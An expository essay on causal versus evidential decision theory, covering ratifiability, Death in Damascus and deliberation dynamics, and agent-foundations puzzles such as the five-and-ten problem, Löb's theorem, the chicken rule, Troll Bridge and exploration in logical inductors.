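Halpern and Pass (2013) already state this condition in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, where they call a strategy "minimax dominated" if its best payoff is below another strategy's worst. They study players who think that changing their own move might change their opponent's. In one example, a firm gains r by suing a competitor, but believes there is a probability ε that its plan will leak and provoke a countersuit costing p. If εp is greater than r, the firm does better not to sue. A CDT agent would not sue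 either, because the leak is a causal influence. EDT requires only a correlation, but the comparison of payoffs is the same. Salcedo (2013), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, also lets a player's beliefs about what others will do depend on the player's own action, and notes that this is why players can be led to choose strictly dominated actions.

Any act that CDT can justify, EDT can justify too, since the two formulas agree when the credences are the same for every act. The reverse fails, as the card example shows when the payoff for passing changes:

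| Payoff for passing | Can CDT rank it first? | Can EDT rank it first? |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | yes | yes |
| $2.00 | no | yes |
| $0.50 | no | no |

The cut-off is $2.50 for CDT and $1 for EDT. Only very bad acts fail EDT's test. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li 2017) uses nearly the same comparison of best and worst outcomes to define an "obviously dominant" strategy, which even a player with limited reasoning ability can recognise as superior.

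In Newcomb's problem, EDT can justify taking only the opaque box or taking both, depending on the agent's beliefs. It can also rank taking only the transparent box joint first, because that box's $1,000 equals the worst payoff from taking both. If taking only the transparent box cost a dollar, neither EDT nor CDT could rank it first.

EDT's permissiveness is not a strong objection on its own. Some of the beliefs that would justify a strange act are absurd, such as certainty that the predictor rewards whoever takes both boxes, and neither formula is meant to determine which beliefs the evidence supports. The objection is stronger where the evidence doesn't settle what the agent should believe, as may be the case for beliefs about its own choice.

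### What limits the choice of beliefs

A predictor's known record limits EDT more than CDT. If the agent accepts that the card will be the other colour 90% of the time, the values of both bets are fixed and EDT must recommend passing for $2. CDT still needs a plain credence in red, which depends on what the agent expects to do. Suppose the card is equally likely to be either colour if the agent passes. Then

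P(red) = 0.1 × P(bet on red) + 0.9 × P(bet on black) + 0.5 × P(pass)

P(red) can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so CDT can still recommend either bet, depending on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each act. A less accurate predictor narrows this range. If it is right only 60% of the time, P(red) must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and if passing pays $3, CDT recommends passing whatever the agent expects to do. It is a separate question whether an act must also remain best once the agent expects to do it.

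Past frequencies can also determine the agent's credences, but the agent has to decide which past cases resemble the present one. The forum post *Two Notions of Best Response* describes a wizard who curses a player on 80% of even-numbered turns and 50% of odd-numbered ones. She can eat a toad first, which is unpleasant but weakens the curse. Suppose eating it is worth 0.1 if she is cursed and 0.9 if she isn't, while not eating it is worth 0 if she is cursed and 1 if she isn't. On even turns, eating has an expected value of 0.26 and not eating 0.20, so she nearly always eats. On odd turns, both options have an expected value of 0.5, and she eats half the time.

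Over all turns, a curse followed 70% of the toads she ate but only about half of those she refused. If she loses count of the turns and uses these overall frequencies, EDT values eating at 0.34 and not eating at 0.5, so it recommends not eating, although eating was at least as good on every turn. CDT uses the overall 65% chance of a curse and favours eating, by 0.38 to 0.35. These frequencies are misleading because she used to eat toads when she knew a curse was more likely. Once she loses count, her choice no longer reflects that knowledge, so an EDT agent has good reason not to use the overall frequencies.

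How often an agent makes a choice also limits whether an observer can justify it. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024) ask when private information could explain someone's overall pattern of choices, given known payoffs and starting beliefs. Suppose the agent knows that 90% of cards are red, but may receive a hint about each one. With $2 for passing, it should bet on black only when its credence in red is 1/2 or less. A hint could explain any single bet on black. But the agent's credences must average 0.9 over many rounds, so they can be 1/2 or less in at most 20% of them. Hints can't explain a pattern of choices in which it bets on black more often than that.

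The simplest safeguard is for the agent to state its credences before it acts. If it puts red at 60%, a bet on red is worth $2.80 under CDT and a bet on black is worth $2.20. The agent can't later defend a bet on black by saying it expected a black card. An EDT agent would have to state a separate credence for each act.

### Justifying an act afterwards

An observer who sees only what an agent did has to guess what it believed. It is easier to find beliefs that justify the agent's actions when it acts more than once, because it may have learned something in between. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) discusses someone who invests in a project and then pulls out. This sequence is dominated, because never investing would have been better whatever the state of the world. Suppose that pulling out costs $2, while staying in earns $10 if the project succeeds and loses $10 if it fails. Investing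 is reasonable if she is 80% confident of success, and pulling out is reasonable if she then learns that the project will fail, even though the two choices together guarantee a loss. The paper shows that information can justify some dominated sequences, but not all.

These tests all assume that the observer knows the payoffs. If the observer can assign any payoffs as well as any beliefs, every act can be justified. Suppose the agent values the act it performed at 1 in every state and every other act at 0. CDT and EDT then both rank that act first, whatever the agent's credences.

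Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, since one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the rewards are. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help identify its reward function, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

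Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations does not rule out silly ones, because some silly explanations are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. One silly explanation is that the agent wants nothing and acts as it does regardless. Another is that it wants exactly what it does at each moment. A short program can construct either explanation from the behaviour itself. They argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account is more complex because it also has to specify the strength of every bias. They also prove that reversing both the rewards and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may be an EDT agent who wants money, a CDT agent who would give up more than $1,000 to avoid being greedy, or someone who wants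 to lose money and always picks the act she values least.

People often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. Such assumptions make it possible to test whether an agent follows CDT. If an observer may assume that the agent cares only about money and can't influence the card, then passing for $2 shows that it doesn't. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes instead that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derives bounds on what its past behaviour reveals about its behaviour in new situations.

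Under CDT and EDT, whether an act is permissible depends on the credences and payoffs the agent has when it chooses, so an act can be impermissible even if its justification is hard to refute. An agent that cares only about money, is 60% confident of red and bets on black has violated CDT, even if no observer can rule out that it was confident of black. The violation is hard to detect because beliefs and desires are hard to observe, which is a difficulty for any theory that evaluates acts by them.

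## When expecting to do something changes whether it is best

When an agent trusts a predictor, the agent's growing confidence that it will choose an act can raise or lower that act in CDT's ranking. With two acts, the effect depends on four payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

### Acts that support or defeat themselves

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, writes the general problem like this:

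| | Predictor expected Up | Predictor expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | a | b |
| Down | c | d |

Let q be the agent's credence that the predictor expected Up. According to CDT, Up is better than Down by

U(Up) − U(Down) = q × (a − c) − (1 − q) × (d − b)

If the two payoffs in each column differ, there are four possibilities:

- a > c and b > d: Up dominates Down.
- c > a and d > b: Down dominates Up.
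- a > c and d > b: each act is better if the predictor expected it, so both acts support themselves. Up is best when q is above (d − b) / (a − c + d − b).
- c > a and b > d: each act is better if the predictor expected the other one, so both acts defeat themselves. Up is best when q is below the same threshold.

Now let p be the agent's credence that it will choose Up, and suppose the predictor is right with probability r whichever act the agent chooses. Then q = rp + (1 − r)(1 − p). If r is above 1/2, q rises from 1 − r to r as p rises from 0 to 1. The agent's expectations can therefore change which act is best under CDT only if the threshold lies between 1 − r and r.

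This makes the earlier case of the red and blue boxes less worrying. With $100 in the red box and $1 in the blue, the threshold is 1/101. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, even an agent sure of taking blue has a credence of 0.01 that the $100 is there. It values red at $1.00 and blue at $0.99, so it takes red. Blue supports itself only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.01%. The condition is easier to meet when the payoffs are closer together. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) describes a "nice demon" that rewards an agent for acting as predicted, with a payoff of 1 for one act and 2 for the other. The lower-paying act then supports itself at any accuracy above 2/3.

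The standard example of self-defeating acts is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down a place, either Damascus or Aleppo, and he is very good at predicting where people will be. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) uses a version in which survival is worth 10 and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1.

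| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If q is her credence that Death will be in Aleppo, CDT assigns a value of 10q to staying and 9 − 10q to fleeing, so it recommends staying if q is above 0.45 and fleeing if q is below it. Suppose Death is right 99% of the time. When she is sure she will stay, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9, so CDT recommends fleeing. When she is sure she will flee, fleeing is worth −0.9 and staying 9.9, so CDT recommends staying. EDT compares 0.1 for staying with −0.9 for fleeing, and recommends staying whatever she expects to do.

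*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden, 2015) uses the name "Decision Dependence" for the view that what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, sometimes depends on what she believes she will do. One objection is that this advice is circular when expecting to do something makes it the right choice. For example, with a nearly infallible predictor, CDT endorses whichever coloured box a person expects to take. Neither a person who expects to take the blue box nor one who expects to take the red box is mistaken about the facts, but one leaves with $1 and the other with $100.

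A defender of CDT can answer that the red box is empty for the person who takes blue, so switching would have gained her nothing. This answer justifies her choice given her expectation, but it doesn't explain why she should have had that expectation.

### Jeffrey's test

Richard Jeffrey developed EDT in *The Logic of Decision*. In its second edition, in 1983, he added a test intended to stop the theory from recommending one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent should choose a ratifiable act, which Jeffrey defined only informally. According to Skyrms's more exact version, an act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

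Σ P(K | A) × payoff(A, K) ≥ Σ P(K | A) × payoff(B, K)

The left side is EDT's value for A, and the right side is the value CDT would give B if the agent were certain of doing A. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing fails the test and taking both boxes passes, because CDT values taking both at $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the agent expects to do.

Skyrms proves that agents who know themselves well enough can be sure in advance that they will choose a ratifiable act. Suppose an agent knows that it will receive some information, perhaps just by thinking, and will then choose whatever CDT ranks best. It also knows how it would break any tie. Several different pieces of information might lead it to choose A, so learning that it chooses A would tell it only that one of them has arrived. Since A is best given each of them, A is also best given only that one of them has arrived. Every act it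 might choose is therefore ratifiable.

In Newcomb's problem, such an agent is certain of taking both boxes before it starts to deliberate. EDT then assigns no well-defined value to taking one box, so it can't recommend it. But in Death in Damascus neither act is ratifiable, so no agent could have all of this self-knowledge.

A person can sometimes have a sensible choice even when no act is ratifiable. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood discusses Andy Egan's case of a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like them gone, unless you are one yourself. Pressing the button is worth 10 if you are not a psychopath and −90 if you are, and not pressing is worth 0. You are virtually certain that only a psychopath would press it. Neither act is ratifiable, because if you decide to press, you should wish you hadn't, and if you decide not to, pressing looks safe.

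Neither act is ratifiable, but Wedgwood thinks it is clearly rational not to press. EDT also recommends not pressing, whereas CDT recommends pressing if your current credence that you are a psychopath is below 0.1. Skyrms suggests that someone who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and do whatever currently has the highest expected value, which here could mean pressing the button.

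### Deliberating until the credences settle

CDT's advice to press relies on a credence that the agent would give up once it decided to press. James Joyce argues that an agent should choose only after taking account of all the information its deliberation can provide. Skyrms had already described how an agent could do this. The agent calculates the value of each act from its present credences, then becomes somewhat more confident that it will choose the act with the higher value. This changes its credences about the prediction, so it recalculates the values, and it repeats the process until its credences stop changing.

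Suppose the woman in Damascus is 90% confident that she will flee, and that Death's accuracy is 99%. In each round she changes her probability of fleeing by 1/40 of the difference between the two values.

| Round | Probability that she flees | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.892 | 8.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.679 | 0.675 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
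| 2 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 5.65 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 5.09 | 3.91 |
| Limit | 0.449 | 0.450 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

If she had decided at the start, she would have stayed, expecting 8.92. That figure doesn't count her decision to stay as evidence that Death is in Damascus. After deliberating, she expects only 4.5 from either act. (Khan gives 0.474 as the final probability of fleeing, but these payoffs and this accuracy give 0.449.) The result is the same wherever she starts, as long as she moves by no more than about a tenth of the difference each time. With larger adjustments, she would keep overshooting and never settle.

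Philosophers disagree about what she should do once her credences have settled. According to Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, Harper held that she may only adopt the mixture itself, which makes her a kind of chance device, while Joyce held that she may pick either act because the two now have equal value. Joyce's answer works only while she doesn't know which act she has picked. If she notices that she is going to flee, staying is worth 9.9 again.

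Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting her decision. He and Wallace have defended CDT by proposing that deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases their proposal relies on calculating expected utility incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

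### When more than one act supports itself

When acts support themselves, deliberation pushes the agent away from the threshold instead of towards it. Weatherson gives an example with these payoffs:

| | Predictor expected Up | Predictor expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

The threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. Suppose the agent trusts the predictor completely. If it starts with a 0.3 credence that it will choose Up, it values Up at 38.2 and Down at 37.4. Its credence in Up therefore rises, which increases Up's advantage over Down, until it is certain of Up. If it starts at 0.2, it values Up at 38.8 and Down at 39.6, and it ends up certain of Down.

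Weatherson finds four views among philosophers who agree that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either act. Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson require the act that has the higher payoff when the predictor is right. Joyce holds that the right act depends on the starting credences. Wedgwood, Dmitri Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett compare the total payoffs in the two rows, a + b and c + d. In the table below, the predictor is almost infallible.

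| View | Red box ($100) or blue box ($1) | Up or Down |
|---|---|---|
| Any self-supporting act is permitted | either | either |
| The best self-supporting act is required | red | Down |
| The starting credences decide | red, unless the agent starts out about 99% sure of blue | Up, if it starts out more than 25% sure of Up |
| The total payoffs decide | red | Up |

Comparing totals gives the same result as applying CDT with a credence of 1/2 in each forecast, which can seem odd when the agent has better evidence. Wedgwood's own reason for his view is that a decision should depend only on how the options compare within each state, because the agent can't choose which state it is in. Up is better by 12 if the predictor expected Up, and Down is better by only 4 if it expected Down, so Up is the better choice on his view. By the same reasoning, it is better not to press Egan's button, because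 pressing is worse by 90 if you are a psychopath and better by only 10 if you aren't.

The view that an agent must choose the best self-supporting act relies on comparing 44 with 34. These payoffs belong to different states, so the comparison is partly about which forecast would be better news. Defenders of CDT reject such comparisons in Newcomb's problem, so they need a reason to allow this one. But Wedgwood's view also has a drawback: an agent that follows it will almost certainly get 34 when a reliable predictor would have rewarded Down with 44.

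Joyce's view is closest to CDT's original formula, but it makes the act depend on a starting credence that may be only a guess. Permitting either act avoids this, but it also permits taking $1 instead of $100 if the predictor is accurate enough. Weatherson concludes that CDT is a family of theories and that no member should be singled out as the real CDT. An argument that one of them can be exploited may therefore not apply to the others.

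### Can self-knowledge bring EDT into line?

Growing confidence in an act doesn't change EDT's values, but learning something that makes the act weaker evidence can. Eells's tickle defence relies on this. In Newcomb's problem, something about the agent must both lead to its choice and allow the predictor to foresee it. Eells argued that in a rational agent this common cause works only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Let T describe those beliefs and desires, and let C be the common cause. Then

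P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Once the agent knows T, its act provides no further evidence about C or the forecast, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

Skyrms objected that deliberation might never get that far. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the objection using the gap between the agent's credence in the million given one-boxing and its credence given two-boxing. EDT favours one box while this gap is above Lewis's threshold of 0.001. Suppose the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's credence that it will take both boxes. The gap is then 0.8 when the agent is undecided (p = 0.5) and shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. An undecided EDT agent leans towards one box, so p falls. When p reaches about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001, the two acts have the same value, and deliberation stops. The agent is then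 nearly certain that it will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Huttegger answers that an agent has no reason to stop thinking just because two acts are equally good. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking as long as the agent reflects, however confident it is of either act. If each round of reflection halved the gap, a gap of 0.8 would fall below 0.001 after ten rounds. EDT would then favour taking both boxes, and the agent would become certain of doing so.

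The model assumes that reflection can reveal everything the predictor relies on. Huttegger accepts that this fails if the agent believes the predictor knows more than the agent does about how it chooses. He says such an agent lacks "integrity", because it thinks something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences what it does. This belief isn't irrational, though it may be uncomfortable, and with Newcomb's payoffs a slight hidden influence is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. If, after reflection, the agent's probability of getting the million is still 0.01 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, EDT assigns one-boxing an expected value $9,000 higher.

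Khan shows that Huttegger's method is less successful in Death in Damascus. Let s be the woman's credence that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and t her credence that he is there if she flees. EDT values staying at 10s and fleeing at 9 − 10t, so it recommends fleeing exactly when s + t is below 0.9. The simplest way for reflection to remove the evidence is to move s and t towards their average, which changes neither their sum nor EDT's recommendation. If s starts at 0.01, for example, she stays if t starts at 0.99 and flees if t starts at 0.8. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the recommendation depends on the difference between the two credences, which reflection removes.

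A causal agent that keeps trusting Death's accuracy reaches the balance between staying and fleeing described above. Khan finds that an evidential agent could reach the same point only if its credences changed in a very specific way, which makes the agreement look forced. But the comparison is uneven, because the evidential agent has reasoned away its trust in Death's accuracy while the causal agent has kept it. If self-knowledge had removed the evidence for both, they would have the same credence that Death is in each city, and the two formulas would agree.

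Skyrms describes a case in which reflection can't remove the evidence. Suppose the agent is certain that the nice demon's prediction is correct. It would give away, as worthless, a ticket that pays $1 if the demon is wrong. If reflection later made it doubt the demon, it would pay something to buy the ticket back, and would lose that money whatever happened. A coherent agent must therefore keep its certainty. EDT values the two acts at 1 and 2 throughout, and chooses the better one. A CDT agent that starts out 90% confident that it will choose the poorer act, and deliberates as Skyrms describes, will end up choosing it. Skyrms allows that a defender of the tickle approach might deny that rational agents can start with such certainty.

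### Dicing with Death

In 2014 Arif Ahmed added a merchant to Death in Damascus and called the new case Dicing with Death. Travel is now free, and survival is still worth 10. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin that decides where the traveller goes. Death can predict whether she buys the toss, but not how the coin will land.

If the fee is 0.1, tossing the coin is worth 4.9 wherever Death is waiting. If q is the credence that Death is in Aleppo, CDT values going to Damascus at 10q and going to Aleppo at 10 − 10q. These average 5, so at least one is always worth more than tossing the coin. CDT therefore never recommends the toss, for the same reason that it never recommended passing for $2 in the card game. If Death is right 99% of the time, EDT values each city at 0.1, so it recommends the toss. Ahmed thinks that tossing the coin is the only rational choice, and that CDT is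 therefore false.

Lu accepts the calculation but defends CDT. A CDT agent's credences settle at 1/2 for each city and 0 for the coin. Lu sees no reason why the agent couldn't then pick a city at random in its head or toss its own coin, which would make the merchant's fee a waste of money. This is a good reply if the agent has free access to randomness that Death can't predict. Skyrms had warned against assuming this, because randomising might be costly and a demon might foresee the result.

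If the agent can't randomise, Lu doubts that Death could predict its choice. Statistics about the agent's past behaviour would be a poor guide to an encounter that happens only once. A perfect simulation of its deliberation would end with the two cities tied, and the final pick would seem random even to the agent. But a pick that seems random to the agent may still have causes, and a simulation that included the agent's way of breaking ties could predict it.

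Lu also compares two versions of a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles before choosing a side, using the gadget makes a goal more likely, and CDT recommends it. In the other version, the goalkeeper chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget now leaves a scar without helping the kicker, and that Dicing with Death resembles this version.

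This comparison is unlikely to persuade anyone who favours the coin. If a kicker really believed that the goalkeeper saved 99% of ordinary shots with his eyes closed, but only half of the randomised ones, he would have the same evidential reason to use the gadget as the traveller has to buy the toss. Lu answers the objection that no such goalkeeper could exist by saying that Death's powers are just as hard to believe. That gives us reason to doubt that anyone could face Ahmed's problem, but it doesn't show that someone who did face it should refuse the coin.

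Lu concedes that CDT agents will do badly if the case is possible and they can't randomise for themselves, but points out that one could also imagine a demon that punishes people just for deliberating as CDT requires. Death, however, responds only to where he expects people to be, so an EDT agent that turned down the coin would be in just as much danger.

Even so, the case doesn't count as exploitation, since the traveller can't opt out without loss and nobody profits from her choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer changes both by replacing Death with a seller, who puts money only in boxes she predicts the buyer won't buy and lets the buyer decline at no cost.

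## What goes wrong when an agent is certain of its own act

In the red and blue box case, an EDT agent that fully trusts the predictor values red at $100 and blue at $1, even when it is almost certain that it will take blue. If it becomes completely certain, its credence that it will take red is zero, so EDT's formula divides by zero and the value of red is undefined. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* therefore states the formula only for propositions with a credence above zero.

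The agent still has to compare the boxes, so it needs some value for red, and its other credences don't restrict what that value can be. If it settles on $50, it takes red, and its certainty that it would take blue was mistaken. If it settles on anything below $1, it takes blue, and its forecast is correct just because it chose a low value.

Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, raises the same problem for a perfectly rational agent. Such an agent has no chance of choosing the worse act, so that act's expected value is undefined, and comparing expected values can't show that the act is worse. One reply is that a real person always has some chance of slipping, but Pruss is not entirely satisfied with it.

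CDT's formula never divides by an act credence, so it has no such gap. But certainty causes trouble beyond division by zero, including for agents that reason by proof. Such agents might well know what they will do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own program already knows its own choice.

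### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program that pays it, which simply hands over whichever bill it takes. Demski and Garrabrant give it these instructions:

- Spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be $0, $5 or $10.
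- If you find a proof in which x is greater than y, take $5.
- Otherwise, take $10.

This looks safe, since taking $10 obviously yields $10. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes $5.

The explanation depends partly on the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where a conditional counts as true whenever its first part is false. If the agent doesn't take the $10, then "if I take $10, I get nothing" and "if I take $10, I get $10" are both true.

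It also depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that, if there is a proof of P, then P is true. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. Writing □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

Löb showed that a system can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can already prove, even though proofs are supposed to guarantee truth. If P is a contradiction, for example, □P → P amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proved its own consistency could also prove a contradiction.

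Now let P be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent eventually finds it and takes $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this argument.
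5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and the agent believes nothing false. The agent goes wrong by treating "if I take $10, I get nothing" as a reason to leave the $10, when the sentence is true only because the agent leaves the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

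Demski and Garrabrant concede that the instructions may seem rigged, because the agent takes $5 only when it finds a proof and $10 by default. They then consider an agent that searches for proofs, starting with the shortest, and acts on the first one that ranks the two acts. In the simple case, this agent takes $10 because the honest proof is very short. But if someone replaces the payment program with a complicated one that provably does the same thing, the honest proof gets longer while the spurious one barely changes in length, so the agent can find the spurious one first.

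People can have equally strange thoughts about acts they know they won't perform. Someone sure of taking the $10 might think that she would take the $5 only if she had gone blind. The thought does her no harm, because it is about the worse option.

### Doing whatever you have proved you won't do

One repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't perform an act immediately performs it. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can easily prove that taking $10 yields $10. If it also proved that taking $10 yields nothing, the two proofs together would show that it doesn't take $10, and the rule would make it take $10. The agent's proof system would then have proved something false about a choice it can check, which a consistent system can't do. So a consistent system has no spurious proof that taking $10 yields nothing.

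*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a program whose search order gives it the same protection. It looks for an act that provably yields the best possible outcome, then the second best, and so on, and performs the first act it finds. If it could prove that it never takes $5, it could also prove "if I take $5, I get $10", because anything follows from a false supposition. It might then take $5, contradicting its proof that it never does.

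This protects the program only when it evaluates its own options. Suppose it has to advise a much simpler program that always outputs "low", although "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. The advising program can prove that the simple one never outputs "medium", conclude that "medium" would be worth 3, and recommend it.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's forum post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, worked out by Sam Eisenstat, in which the chicken rule itself leads an agent to choose badly. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 to the agent, not crossing is worth 0, and crossing when the bridge blows up is worth −10. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason".

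In the purely logical version, the agent relies on proofs in ordinary arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it can't prove that crossing is safe, and it understandably stays off. Oddly, it also proves that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

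A version with probabilities is more worrying, because the agent should now be able to take a small risk. The agent is certain of whatever it can prove. If it gives crossing probability zero, the chicken rule makes it cross. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected value, and stays off the bridge if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let Q be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

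1. Suppose that Q is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of Q, so it can't have crossed because crossing had the higher expected value. Staying off was worth more.
3. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. This shows that if Q is provable, Q is true, and the agent can prove as much.
5. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable. The agent values crossing at −10 and stays off.

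If the agent had crossed because it expected to gain, the troll would have let it pass. If it thought there was a 1% chance that it would cross for the wrong reason, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But the argument doesn't depend on that chance, and it barely depends on the payoffs. The agent would stay off the bridge even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion.

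A commenter on the post thought the logical version sounded sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that it's consistent, which means it's inconsistent, so it had better not cross. Demski grants that this reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but compares it to chess. A player working out what would follow from a move shouldn't start by assuming that she must have gone mad to make it and will therefore play the rest of the game badly. Otherwise, she could reject a good move only because she has always rejected it. I find this reply much stronger for the probabilistic agent, which doesn't need a proof of safety before it acts.

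The bridge agent reasons much like the EDT agent that won't pet the kitten. Both add the act to what they know, infer that something is wrong with them, and decline. But the kitten agent already had a reason to associate petting with the parasite, whereas the bridge agent's only evidence against crossing is an argument that depends on its own refusal.

Demski describes the result as a catch-22. An agent that uses the chicken rule can fail at Troll Bridge, but dropping the rule brings back spurious proofs, which he considers much more common than troll bridges.

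### Giving every act a positive probability

A simpler repair is to require the agent to give every act nonzero credence, as Everitt and colleagues do in their self-model. This removes the division by zero, but the resulting value may still not be sensible, because the agent may associate an unlikely act with whatever could make it happen.

Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will choose the best act only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose that the agent in the five-and-ten problem expects to take $5 unless they do, and that the damage would cost it $20. Under EDT, taking $10 is then worth $10 − $20 = −$10, and taking $5 is worth $5. The probability of a cosmic ray makes no difference, as long as it isn't zero.

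The agent might also give some credence to taking the $10 for a good reason. If r is its credence that a ray will make it take $10 and g its credence that it will do so with its circuits intact, then

V(take $10) = 10 − 20 × r / (r + g)

This value is more than $5 only if g is more than three times r. An EDT agent that is nearly certain of taking $5 may not meet that condition. If it doesn't, it values taking $10 too low to choose it, so it takes $5, as it predicted. CDT doesn't count the act as evidence of damage, so it values taking $10 at nearly $10 if rays are rare.

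A little uncertainty may not stop the proofs either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent only 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual argument on the assumption that it does.

### Trying acts at random

The agent could sometimes take the $10, rather than only believe that it might. This is called exploration. Scott Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why a learning agent might need it. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by running a kind of betting market, in which traders who bet well gain influence. Suppose one very rich trader keeps betting that the agent will get nothing if it takes $10. The agent believes the market and takes $5. The bet was conditional on taking $10, so it is cancelled. The trader keeps its money and can make the same bet the next day.

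If the agent picks a bill at random in a small fraction of rounds, the trader starts losing money, and the agent learns to take $10 in nearly all the others. The agent must not be able to predict which rounds will be random, because it could then treat them as a special case and learn nothing from them about the rest.

Exploration is risky for an agent that could do something irreversible. In a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

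Exploration can also mislead the agent, because an act performed at random may have different consequences from the same act performed as a habit. Garrabrant describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent gains a little by taking $10 instead of $5, but gains much more if a predictor expects it to take $5. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets $100 multiplied by the predictor's credence that it will take $5. Suppose also that in 1% of rounds it explores by taking the bill it doesn't usually take.

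| | Agent usually takes $5 | Agent usually takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in a round when it takes $5 | $104 | $6 |
| Payoff in a round when it takes $10 | $109 | $11 |

Whichever option it usually takes, the agent finds that taking $10 pays $5 more. It therefore learns to take $10 nearly always, and its usual payoff falls from $104 to $11. The random choices carry no information about the forecast, so an agent that uses them to estimate EDT's values ends up choosing as CDT would. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related result. In problems like Newcomb's, learners that estimate the value of each act from experience can't settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable, such as one-boxing.

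Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar example, in which a security guard applies for a job with an interviewer who can read her character. The interviewer wouldn't hire a guard who steals whenever it pays. But a single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, so exploration makes stealing look better than it is.

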